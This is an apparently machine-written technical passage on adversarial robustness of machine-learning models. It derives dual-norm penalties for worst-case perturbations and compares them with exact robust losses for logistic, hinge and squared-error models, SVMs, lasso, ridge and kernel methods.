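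When several perturbations maximize the linearized loss, they all give the same penalty, but their true losses can differ. For example, the loss $x_1 + x_2^2$ has gradient $(1, 0)$ at the origin. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the sign step moves only $x_1$ and reaches a loss of 0.10, while moving $x_2$ by 0.1 as well gives a loss of 0.11.

Ties also put kinks in the penalty, which matters for minimising it by gradient descent. As a function of $g$, the dual norm is differentiable exactly where the maximising $v$ is unique, and its gradient there is $v$. So the L1 norm has a kink wherever an entry of $g$ is zero, and the L-infinity norm has one wherever two entries tie for largest in absolute value. The L2 norm has a kink only at $g=0$.

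### Weighted norms and other perturbation sets

Features often come in different units, or are easier to alter in some cases than in others. Suppose coordinate $i$ may move by up to $\epsilon r_i$. The coordinates are still independent, and the same argument as before gives the penalty

$$\epsilon\sum_i r_i|g_i|.$$

If the adversary can move the third feature of the logistic example four times as far as the other two, the predicted loss rises from 0.407 to 0.448. Setting $r_i = 0$ means the adversary cannot change feature $i$. A weighted L2 budget, $\sqrt{\delta^\top A\delta}\le\epsilon$ with $A$ a positive definite matrix, gives the penalty $\epsilon\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1}g}$. The penalty uses the inverse of $A$ because the adversary can move farther in directions that $A$ weights less.

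The derivation doesn't really need a norm at all. For any closed, bounded convex set $S$ of perturbations, the first-order estimate is

$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+h_S(g),\qquad h_S(g)=\max_{\delta\in S}g\cdot\delta.$$

Mathematicians call $h_S$ the support function of $S$. If $S$ is a norm ball of radius $\epsilon$, then $h_S(g)$ is $\epsilon\|g\|_*$.

Norm balls are symmetric, so replacing $g$ with $-g$ leaves the penalty unchanged. Other perturbation sets may not be symmetric. For example, an adversary who can only add ink to a page can raise each coordinate by up to $\epsilon$ but can't lower it. The penalty is then $\epsilon$ times the sum of the positive entries of $g$. In the logistic example, only the second entry is positive, and the predicted loss is 0.340.

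Support functions also make it easy to combine attacks. If the adversary can add a perturbation from one set to a perturbation from another, the two penalties add. For example, suppose the adversary has the usual L-infinity budget and may also brighten or darken the whole image by up to $\kappa$. The penalty becomes

$$\epsilon\|g\|_1 + \kappa\Big|\sum_i g_i\Big|.$$

An adversary who must choose one of the two sets gets the larger of the two penalties.

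The penalty does not require the set of allowed perturbations to be convex, because a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For example, if an adversary may change any $k$ coordinates by up to $\epsilon$ each, the set is not convex, and the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute entries of $g$.

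### Keeping pixels in their valid range

The norm ball ignores the limits on pixel values in an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then $x+\delta$ has to stay in that range too. Coordinate $i$ therefore has limited room $\rho_i$ to move in its harmful direction, where $\rho_i$ is $1-x_i$ if $g_i$ is positive and $x_i$ if $g_i$ is negative.

With an L-infinity budget, the coordinates remain independent, and the penalty becomes

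$$\sum_i |g_i|\min(\epsilon,\rho_i).$$

Taking the sign step and then clipping each value back into range gives exactly this maximum. Clipping can make a large difference. Suppose the inputs of the logistic example must stay between 0 and 1. At the point $x = (1, 1, 0)$, the sign step would raise the second coordinate above 1 and lower the third below 0. Clipping keeps both where they are, so only the first coordinate contributes, and the predicted loss drops from 0.407 to 0.367.

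Goodfellow and colleagues describe the pixels of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as essentially binary, so most of them can move in only one direction without leaving the valid range. If the gradient's signs were unrelated to the pixel values, clipping to that range would remove about half of the penalty on such images.

Under an L1 budget, clipping the unconstrained answer leaves most of the budget unused. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, use a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. The unconstrained rule would move one value by 12, but each value's range is only 1 wide. They prove that the best perturbation pushes the steepest coordinate to the end of its range, then the next steepest, and so on until the budget runs out. The penalty is the sum of $\rho_i|g_i|$ over these coordinates, with a partial contribution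 from the last.

For an image with uniformly random pixel values, each coordinate has room to move by one half on average, so a budget of $\epsilon$ should cover about $2\epsilon$ coordinates. Croce and Hein find that the expected number is slightly higher over a reasonable range of budgets. With a budget of 12, the best L1 perturbation changes more than 24 values on average, while the simple formula predicts only one.

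They also found that earlier L1 versions of PGD moved the perturbed image back into the L1 ball and then clipped it, which left part of the allowed set out of reach. The attacks were weaker than they should have been, so published results made the defences tested against them look more robust than they were.

With an L2 budget, each coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient until it reaches the limit of its allowed range, and the remaining coordinates use the leftover budget.

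### Comparing budgets fairly

The L1 adversary looks weakest in the table of predicted losses, but a budget of 0.1 allows much less change in the L1 norm than in the L-infinity norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest matching the budgets by the typical change per coordinate. A perturbation that moves every coordinate by $\epsilon_\infty$ has Lp norm $\epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, so they set

$$\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}.$$

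Multiplying this by the dual norm gives

$$\epsilon_p\|g\|_q = \epsilon_\infty\, d\,\left(\frac1d\sum_i|g_i|^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

The power of $d$ is the same for every $p$, because $1/p$ from the budget and $1/q$ from the dual norm add to 1. The last factor measures the typical size of a gradient coordinate, using the mean absolute value for an L-infinity budget, the root mean square for L2 and the maximum for L1. If all the coordinates have the same size, these are equal, and the predicted increase in loss is the same for every $p$.

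When the gradient entries differ in absolute value, the last factor grows with $q$, so matching the budgets reverses the earlier order. In the logistic example, the matched budgets are 0.1 for L-infinity, 0.173 for L2 and 0.3 for L1, and the predicted losses are 0.407, 0.420 and 0.475. For a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed entries, the root mean square is 1.25 times the mean absolute value, and the largest absolute value is typically four to five times that mean. The factor $d$ doesn't by itself make larger images more vulnerable, since the typical gradient entry may shrink as $d$ grows.

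Researchers don't usually match budgets across norms. Croce and Hein give the common choices for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Budgets matched to 8/255 would be 1.74 for L2 and 96.4 for L1, about 3.5 and 8 times the common choices, so robustness figures for the three norms are not directly comparable.

A decent reason to keep the L1 budget below its matched value is that the matched value allows perturbations people would probably notice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also defend their rescaling by arguing that it keeps the ratio between the L2 norms of the image and the perturbation at or above a fixed minimum. That argument works for $p\ge2$ but fails for L1, where the adversary can concentrate the change. The matched L1 budget of 96.4 can switch 96 pixel values from one end of the range to the other, which gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 9.8,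 far above the matched L2 budget of 1.74.

### Random noise

Suppose that instead of an adversary, chance picks each $\delta_i$ independently and uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The average of $g\cdot\delta$ is zero. The variance of each $\delta_i$ is $\epsilon^2/3$, so the standard deviation of $g\cdot\delta$ is $\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt3$. An adversary with the same budget gets $\epsilon\|g\|_1$. The ratio between them is

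$$\frac{\epsilon\|g\|_1}{\epsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt3} = \sqrt{3d}\,\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is again the angle between the gradient and its sign vector. If all entries of $g$ have the same size, the cosine is 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with $d = 3072$, the adversary's effect is then $\sqrt{9216} = 96$ times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. The probability that noise achieves even a tenth of the adversary's effect is below $10^{-20}$.

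The ratio depends on how widely the gradient spreads over the coordinates. It is about 77 when the entries are normally distributed. If only one entry is nonzero, it is $\sqrt3$ in any dimension, because the noise then contributes only one term and no cancellation can occur.

Noise changes the average loss through curvature. To second order, the change is $\epsilon^2/6$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives along the coordinate axes. In the logistic example, this is about 0.0017, compared with 0.094 for the adversary.

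One can also ask how much larger noise has to be than an adversarial perturbation before it changes the classifier's answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that for linear classifiers the factor grows like $\sqrt d$. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extend this to noise drawn uniformly from any Lp ball. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the factor is of the order of

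$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|w\|_q}{\|w\|_2},$$

with constants that depend on how often the noise has to succeed. The dual norm appears here because it determines the adversary's side of the comparison. When $w$ points in a random direction, the factor is of order $\sqrt d$ for every $p$ above 1 and of order $\sqrt{d\ln d}$ for $p=1$. Franceschi and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input, and they report that it accurately predicts the noise robustness of deep image classifiers.

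Training on random noise also gives little protection, because the noise is a weak attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise in every pixel, then attacked them with FGSM at a budget of 0.25. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. The error was 86.2% after training on noise of exactly $\pm\epsilon$ per pixel and 90.4% after training on uniform noise. Training on FGSM perturbations reduced it to 17.9%.

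## For which models is the formula exact?

A linear model computes a score $w\cdot x+b$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes this score by $w\cdot\delta$. The score's gradient is $w$ at every input, so its first-order expansion has no remainder. For a budget $\epsilon$ of any size, the possible changes in the score are exactly the values from $-\epsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\epsilon\|w\|_*$.

Even for a linear model, the formula for the loss is usually only approximate. The loss is a function of the score, and its input gradient is $w$ times the slope of that function. The formula therefore replaces the loss with its tangent at the clean score, over a distance of $\epsilon\|w\|_*$. It is exact only if the loss is linear between the clean score and the worst-case score.

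The exact robust loss is easy to compute anyway. The adversary is choosing a number from an interval, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove this for essentially any convex loss $\ell$ of the score:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)=\max\big\{\ell(w\cdot x-a),\ \ell(w\cdot x+a)\big\},\qquad a=\epsilon\|w\|_*.$$

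In classification, the worse end is the one that lowers the margin $m$ by $a$. In regression, it is the one that pushes the prediction further from the correct value, so the residual $r$ (the correct value minus the prediction) grows by $a$ in absolute value. Four common losses then give:

| Loss | Exact robust loss | First-order formula | When the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\lvert r\rvert + a$ | $\lvert r\rvert + a$ | whenever $r\ne0$ |
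| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m+a)$ | $1-m+a$ if $m<1$, and 0 if $m>1$ | if $m<1$ or $m\ge1+a$ |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{a-m})$ | $\ln(1+e^{-m})+a/(1+e^{m})$ | only if $a=0$ |
| Squared error | $(\lvert r\rvert+a)^2$ | $r^2+2\lvert r\rvert a$ | only if $a=0$ |

The formula can get the loss wrong even when the gradient gives the best attack. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM finds the true worst perturbation for logistic regression under an L-infinity budget. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) derives the same result for linear regression when the residual is nonzero. In the logistic case, the perturbation depends only on the weights and the label, so the same perturbation is the worst attack on every example with a given label. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, its error rate was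 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under this attack with a budget of 0.25.

### Absolute error and hinge loss

For the absolute error $|r|$, the formula is exact for any budget unless the clean residual is zero, where the gradient is undefined. The adversary pushes the residual away from zero, so the residual never crosses the kink there.

The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. It penalises wrong predictions and correct ones with margins below 1, and it is zero for margins above 1. If the clean margin is below 1, the adversary moves along the sloping part of the loss and the formula is exact. If the clean margin is above 1, the gradient is zero, so the formula gives no increase in loss. This is right only if the attack leaves the margin at 1 or higher.

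For example, the weights of the logistic example, $w=(2,-1,0.5)$, can be reused with the hinge loss and an L-infinity budget. The input $(1, 0.8, 0)$ has a margin of 1.2 for the label $+1$, so its hinge loss is 0. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the score can fall by 0.35, and the robust loss is 0.15. With $\epsilon=0.5$, it can fall by 1.75, which makes the prediction wrong and raises the robust loss to 1.55. The formula gives 0 in both cases.

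### Logistic loss

The logistic loss curves everywhere, so the formula always underestimates the damage, but the error may be small. In the running example, where the clean margin is 1, the exact robust loss at $\epsilon=0.1$ is

$$\ln(1+e^{0.35-1})=0.420,$$

compared with a prediction of 0.407. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the true value is 1.137 and the prediction is 0.784. The gap keeps growing because the loss steepens as the margin falls. For large budgets, the true loss rises by almost 3.5 per unit of $\epsilon$, while the formula's rate stays at 0.941.

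The classifier's answer can change once $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ exceeds the margin, which happens here at $\epsilon = 1/3.5 = 0.286$, where the true loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The first-order estimate doesn't reach 0.693 until $\epsilon = 0.404$, so someone who relied on it would wrongly consider the prediction safe for budgets between 0.286 and 0.404.

### Squared error

For squared error, the formula omits exactly one term:

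$$(|r|+a)^2 = \underbrace{r^2+2|r|a}_{\text{first-order formula}}+\;a^2.$$

Ma and colleagues note that a second-order expansion recovers the missing term, since such an expansion is exact for a quadratic loss. The term is relatively small when the residual is large, but it is the entire robust loss when the residual is zero.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which this happens on all of the data. A linear model has $d$ inputs, but only the first varies in the data, and the others are always zero. Gradient descent learns the correct weight for the first input and leaves the other weights at their random starting values, because they don't affect the loss when their inputs are zero. The clean loss is zero on all of the data, and so is the input gradient, which is proportional to the residual. An adversary who can alter the unused inputs can still cause a loss of order $\epsilon^2d^2\sigma^2$,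 where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. With 1,000 unused inputs, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the loss (half the squared error) rises from 0 to about 0.32, while the formula predicts no change.

Models with small but nonzero residuals have a milder version of this problem. For Gaussian inputs and an L2 budget, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the average robust loss in terms of the average clean loss $R$, measured as half the squared error:

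$$R+\epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\|w\|_2\sqrt{2R}+\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The middle term is the average first-order penalty. It shrinks as the model fits better, while the last term does not depend on the fit. The last term is larger once $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ exceeds about 1.6 times the root-mean-square residual.

### Training on the truncated loss

Leaving out the squared term also changes which weights training prefers. Take a single training example with input 1 and correct output 1, and a model with one weight $w$ and no intercept. The exact robust loss is

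$$\big(|1-w|+\epsilon|w|\big)^2,$$

which is convex in $w$, because it is the square of a non-negative convex function. The first-order version is

$$(1-w)^2+2\epsilon|1-w||w|.$$

For $w$ between 0 and 1, the second derivative of the truncated objective is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is negative when $\epsilon$ is above 0.5. The objective is then non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. With an input of $x$ instead of 1, the objective is non-convex when $\epsilon$ is above $|x|/2$.

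A bigger problem is that the truncated objective can have its minimum in the wrong place. It is zero at $w=1$ for every budget $\epsilon$, so fitting the example perfectly always minimises it. With $\epsilon=2$, however, the true robust loss is 4 at $w=1$ and reaches its minimum of 1 at $w=0$.

The formula can fail more badly for the logistic loss. With input 1, label $+1$ and $\epsilon=2$, the first-order objective approaches zero as $w$ grows, because confident predictions have tiny gradients. At $w=10$ it is about 0.001, but the true robust loss is 10. The true robust loss is again lowest at $w=0$, where it is 0.693. A budget twice the size of the input is extreme, and the two objectives are close when the budget is small enough.

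For a linear classifier, there is little reason to risk using the approximation, because the exact robust logistic loss is no harder to compute and is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) relies on that convexity to analyse gradient descent on this loss.

### Models with several outputs

Lyu and colleagues remarked that the exact problem is non-trivial even for linear regression, which seems to contradict the closed form $(|r|+a)^2$. They also doubted that the first-order approximation would help, because it makes the training problem non-convex.

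The difference is the number of outputs. Lyu and colleagues' model has a weight matrix $\Theta$ and a vector of targets, so the adversary maximises the length of a residual vector. The reachable predictions then fill a shape that may have exponentially many corners, whereas for a single output they form an interval with only two ends to check.

For an L-infinity budget, the general problem is NP-hard. Suppose $\Theta$ has one row per edge of a graph, with $+1$ and $-1$ in the columns of the two nodes it joins, and suppose the clean residual is zero. A perturbation of $\pm\epsilon$ at each node then sorts the nodes into two groups, and the squared length of the change in output is $4\epsilon^2$ times the number of edges between the groups, so maximising it solves max-cut. The problem is easier for L1 and L2 budgets. An L1 ball has only $2d$ corners, so the adversary can check them all. With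 an L2 budget and zero residual, the maximum length of the change in output is $\epsilon$ times the largest singular value of $\Theta$.

A classifier with more than two classes has several outputs too. Softmax regression, the usual linear version, has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. An adversary can reduce the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $k$ by up to $\epsilon\|w_k-w_y\|_*$, but the best perturbation against one rival may do little against another. If $m_k$ is the lead over rival $k$, assuming the worst for all rivals at once gives the upper bound

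$$\ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{\epsilon\|w_k-w_y\|_*-m_k}\Big).$$

This upper bound is exact for two classes. With more classes, the true robust loss usually lies between the first-order estimate and the upper bound. Suppose two rival classes each trail the correct class by 2 in logit, with weight differences $w_k-w_y$ of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the first-order estimate is 0.346, the true robust loss is 0.408 and the upper bound is 0.551.

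It is simpler to determine whether the adversary can change the prediction, because only one rival class has to overtake the correct one. The prediction is safe exactly when $m_k>\epsilon\|w_k-w_y\|_*$ for every rival class $k$.

### Comparison with weight decay

Weight decay keeps a model's weights small by adding a multiple of their size to the training loss. The L1 version adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$, which is also the norm that appears in the robust logistic loss under an L-infinity budget. The two methods look similar, but the robust loss has the norm inside the logarithm:

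$$\ln\big(1+e^{\epsilon\|w\|_1-m}\big).$$

(The version that Goodfellow and colleagues print multiplies the norm by the label, which would make the attack lower the loss of examples labelled $-1$.)

It matters that the norm is inside the loss, because the loss flattens out when the margin is large. Suppose $\epsilon\|w\|_1=3.5$. For an example with a margin of 10, the robust loss is only 0.0015, since even the worst perturbation leaves a margin of 6.5. L1 weight decay with coefficient $\epsilon$ would still add 3.5. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. They caution that the penalty is not guaranteed to disappear during training, and that adversarial training makes underfitting worse if the model already underfits its data.

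The first-order formula captures part of this effect. For logistic regression, the average penalty is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ times the average probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This is weight decay with a coefficient that falls as the model improves. With $\epsilon=0.25$ and an average wrong-label probability of 1%, the coefficient is 0.0025.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training with L1 weight decay on maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. Adversarial training on MNIST with $\epsilon=0.25$ gave good results. L1 weight decay on the first layer kept the training error above 5%, even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than $\epsilon$. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit. They argue that weight decay overestimates the damage a perturbation can do, and does so even more with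 several classes or hidden layers, because it does not account for the same perturbation having to act on all the units at once.

That experiment is weak evidence about linear models because it didn't use one. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) notes that Goodfellow and colleagues reported no weight-decay experiment for logistic regression, and argues that the contrast is smaller than it looks. A newly initialised model fits badly, so most examples lie where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line, and there the norm acts as if it were added to the loss. With a budget of around 0.25, the model stays in that region for much of training.

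*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports a more favourable result for weight decay in a network. It compares two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained with L2 weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.1. The copy with stronger decay had a lower test error (1.2% against 1.6%), and larger perturbations were needed to change its answers. The paper concludes that weight decay helps "at least in simple setups" but is not a full solution. This result doesn't contradict the maxout experiment, which used a different norm, architecture and coefficient.

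### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a multiple of a norm of $w$. The norm is outside the loss, as in weight decay, yet this objective is exactly a robust loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, obtain this result by giving the adversary one budget $c$ to divide among all the training examples:

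$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-m_i(\delta_i)\big)=\sum_i\max(0,1-m_i)+c\|w\|_*,$$

where $m_i(\delta_i)$ is the margin of example $i$ after the perturbation. The equation holds if the data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training example right.

The proof starts from the fact that perturbing example $i$ raises its hinge loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\|w\|_*$, so the total increase is at most $c\|w\|_*$. The adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget $c$ on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so its loss can rise by the full $c\|w\|_*$. Because the data are not separable, such an example exists for every $w$ and $b$.

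If each example has its own budget, the adversary must use part of the total on examples with large margins, where it may not increase the loss. Suppose $\|w\|_*=1$ and two examples have margins of 3 and $-0.5$. Their total hinge loss is 1.5. Giving each a budget of 1 raises the total to only 2.5, because the first example still has a margin of 2 and so no loss. A shared budget of 2, all used on the second example, raises it to 3.5. So for the same total budget, the SVM objective is never lower than the robust loss with separate budgets. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' view of weight decay as the more pessimistic method, since for the hinge loss it protects against an adversary who can concentrate the whole budget on the worst-classified example.

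Xu and colleagues stress a different comparison, in which separate budgets are the pessimistic choice. If the total perturbation is at most $c$ but nobody knows which examples it affects, separate budgets must allow $c$ for each of the $N$ examples. The total may then reach $Nc$, and the penalty can be $N$ times too large. They suggest this explains why ordinary SVMs often outperform robust classifiers with separate budgets when the disturbance is noise rather than an attack.

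They also use the equivalence to explain why SVMs work on new data. The test set can be treated as a perturbed copy of the training set, because with enough data almost every test example has a nearby training example with the same label. The norm penalty limits how much the loss can grow from the training set to the test set. From this they prove that the regularised SVM's expected performance converges to the best possible as the amount of data grows, without using the usual measures of complexity for a family of classifiers.

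In practice, the equivalence means that the regulariser should be the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tests this on spam and malicious PDF files. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, which corresponds roughly to an L1 budget, so the matching penalty is the L-infinity norm of the weights. This penalty spreads the weights evenly, so no single word can change the score by much. Of the five SVMs compared in the paper, the one with this penalty lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

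The L-infinity penalty did best in the test on PDF files, even though the test doesn't match the theory exactly. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal might break the file. The set of allowed perturbations is therefore not symmetric, and the exact penalty would depend only on the weights of keywords that make a file look harmless.

### Lasso and ridge regression

Separate budgets and squared error bring the penalty back inside the loss. Averaging the exact robust loss over the training data gives

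$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i^2\;+\;2\epsilon\|w\|_*\,\frac1N\sum_i|r_i|\;+\;\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2.$$

For an L-infinity budget, the middle term resembles the penalty of lasso regression, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the mean squared error and sets some weights to exactly zero. For an L2 budget, the last term is the penalty of ridge regression, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ and shrinks the weights without setting them to zero. Unlike the fixed $\lambda$ in these methods, the middle term's coefficient depends on the residuals.

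The coefficient is constant if all the correct outputs are positive, every feature averages zero over the data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds the correct output. All the residuals are then positive, and their mean is the mean output $\bar y$ because the predictions average zero, so the coefficient is $2\epsilon\bar y$. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, robust regression with an L-infinity budget has the same solution as the lasso for some $\lambda$, and they note that a similar argument links L2 budgets to ridge regression. The conditions are restrictive, but the paper also shows that the solutions stay approximately equal when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero.

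Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the methods on real data, using ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. They plotted each weight against the strength of the lasso penalty or the size of the L-infinity budget. The plots are similar, and both methods set some weights to zero.

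Ridge regression and the L2 budget differ more. Ridge weights shrink gradually and never quite reach zero, while the robust weights all collapse to zero at a budget of about 0.32. The 2023 paper explains the collapse by proving that zero weights are optimal exactly when

$$\epsilon\ge\frac{\big\|\sum_i y_ix_i\big\|}{\sum_i|y_i|},$$

with the numerator measured in the budget's norm. For the single example with $x=y=1$, this threshold is 1, which is why $w=0$ was the best choice at $\epsilon=2$.

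Because the changing coefficient contains the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise in the outputs, robust regression lets one choose $\epsilon$ with a theoretical guarantee without knowing the noise level. The lasso requires the noise level to choose $\lambda$ with such a guarantee. If $e$ is the vector of noise in the outputs and $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the lasso guarantee that Ribeiro and colleagues quote requires $\lambda$ above $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/N$, which doubles when the noise doubles. Their guarantee for robust regression requires $\epsilon$ above $3\|X^\top e\|_\infty/\|e\|_1$, which stays the same. When predicting a wheat trait from genes, robust regression with $\epsilon$ chosen this way performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

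Changing how the budget applies to the data can put the penalty outside the loss again. Suppose the adversary may change each feature by a total of up to $\epsilon$ over all the examples, measured in the L2 norm. If $r$ now denotes the vector of all the residuals, the largest possible value of its length is exactly

$$\|r\|_2+\epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

This is the objective of the square-root lasso. The formula is exact because the adversary can change every feature so that each change pushes the residual vector further in the direction it already points, and the vector's length grows linearly in that direction. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, determine which uncertainty models and losses make robust linear regression equivalent to adding a penalty.

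### Models that fit the data perfectly

If a linear model has more weights than training examples, many choices of $w$ usually fit the data perfectly. The residuals and the first-order penalty are then zero, so the formula assigns the same loss to every perfect fit. The exact robust loss of a perfect fit is $\epsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, which is lowest for the fit whose weights have the smallest dual norm.

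Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this smallest-norm fit has the lowest worst-case loss overall for every budget up to a positive threshold that they compute from the data. With an L-infinity budget, it is the fit with the smallest L1 norm, and with an L2 budget, the fit with the smallest L2 norm. The lasso and ridge regression approach the same solutions only as their penalty weight $\lambda$ goes to zero.

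The difference comes from the slope of the loss near a perfect fit. Ordinary squared error is flat at $r=0$, so ridge regression can always lower its objective by allowing small residuals in exchange for smaller weights. The robust loss $(|r|+a)^2$ has a kink at $r=0$, with a slope of magnitude $2a$ on either side. Even small residuals therefore raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size, and when the budget is below the threshold, this increase outweighs the reduction from smaller weights. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of robust regression dropped abruptly to zero as the budget fell past the predicted threshold.

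A larger threshold also gives a better guarantee on new data, because the bound on how much an attack can raise the root-mean-square error contains the test budget divided by the threshold. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, the threshold grew relative to the typical size of the inputs as they added features, so more features made the smallest-norm fit more robust. This requires the norms to match. If the model has the smallest L2 norm but the attacker's budget is measured in the L-infinity norm, the corresponding bound grows like the square root of the number of features.

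### Kernel methods

Kernel methods fit nonlinear functions with the mathematics of linear models. They map each input $x$ to a list of features $\phi(x)$, which may be infinitely long, and apply a linear function to the features. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ without computing the features themselves. The prediction $f(x)$ is linear in the features but not in the input, so it matters whether the adversary perturbs the features or the input.

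The linear results carry over to perturbations of the features, and Xu and colleagues extend their SVM theorem to kernels. However, some popular kernels, including the Gaussian, make any training set separable in feature space. Every example may then have a margin above 1, so the hinge loss plus the penalty is only an upper bound on the robust loss.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, do the same for regression with squared error. If the adversary can move the features by up to $\epsilon$, the robust loss is exactly

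$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\epsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2,$$

where $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ is the norm of $f$ in feature space. This is also an upper bound on the loss from any change to the input that moves the features by at most $\epsilon$. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2}$, the squared distance between two feature vectors is $2-2k(x,x')$, so the bound covers input perturbations up to an L2 size of

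$$\sqrt{\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{2}{2-\epsilon^2}}.$$

The paper's table has $\epsilon$ where it should have $\epsilon^2$, which overstates the protection for budgets below 1. At $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the correct radius is 0.071, while the table's formula gives 0.226.

The bound can be loose, because most small movements in feature space don't correspond to any real input. Even so, training on it worked well in the paper's experiments on Abalone, a dataset about shellfish. The researchers scored each model by the share of the output variation it explained, where a negative score is worse than always predicting the average. Under an L-infinity attack of size 0.1, the model trained with a feature budget of 0.1 scored 0.30, and one trained directly on L-infinity input perturbations scored $-0.11$. On clean data, the first model did worse, scoring 0.38 against the second's 0.57. The researchers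 suspect that the feature-space objective is easier to optimise. That is plausible, since the input-space method has to search for each perturbation and may fail to find the worst one.

Kernel methods have no general closed form for the worst-case loss when the input itself is perturbed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) start from the first-order formula rather than the feature-space bound, which they consider often too conservative. The penalty on each example is $\epsilon|\ell'(f(x))|\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss. The objective may be non-convex in $f$ because, as in the one-weight example, the penalty multiplies two quantities that both depend on the model. The exact robust objective would be convex in $f$ for a convex loss, but evaluating it requires solving a hard maximisation for each example.

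Yadav and colleagues restore convexity by replacing the slope with its largest possible value. For the logistic loss in binary classification this is 1, so they minimise

$$\sum_i\Big[\ell_i\big(f(x_i)\big)+\epsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_*\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|f\|_{\mathcal H}^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. They describe the method as using an upper bound on the robust loss. For a nonlinear $f$, though, it bounds only the first-order estimate, because the gradient of $f$ may be larger elsewhere within the budget. For a linear $f$ and an L-infinity budget, the penalty is L1 weight decay with coefficient $\epsilon$, which remains at full strength however confident the predictions are.

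In the experiments, this training made kernel logistic regression more robust but less accurate on clean data. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the Gaussian-kernel classifier trained this way had the lowest clean accuracy of the models compared.

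## Does linearity explain why FGSM works?

FGSM computes one gradient and takes one large step, so it is a little surprising that it fools deep networks at all. The 2013 paper that first reported adversarial examples suggested that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks causes them, which would make them hard to find. It compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a randomly drawn real number is almost never rational. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

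### Many small changes add up

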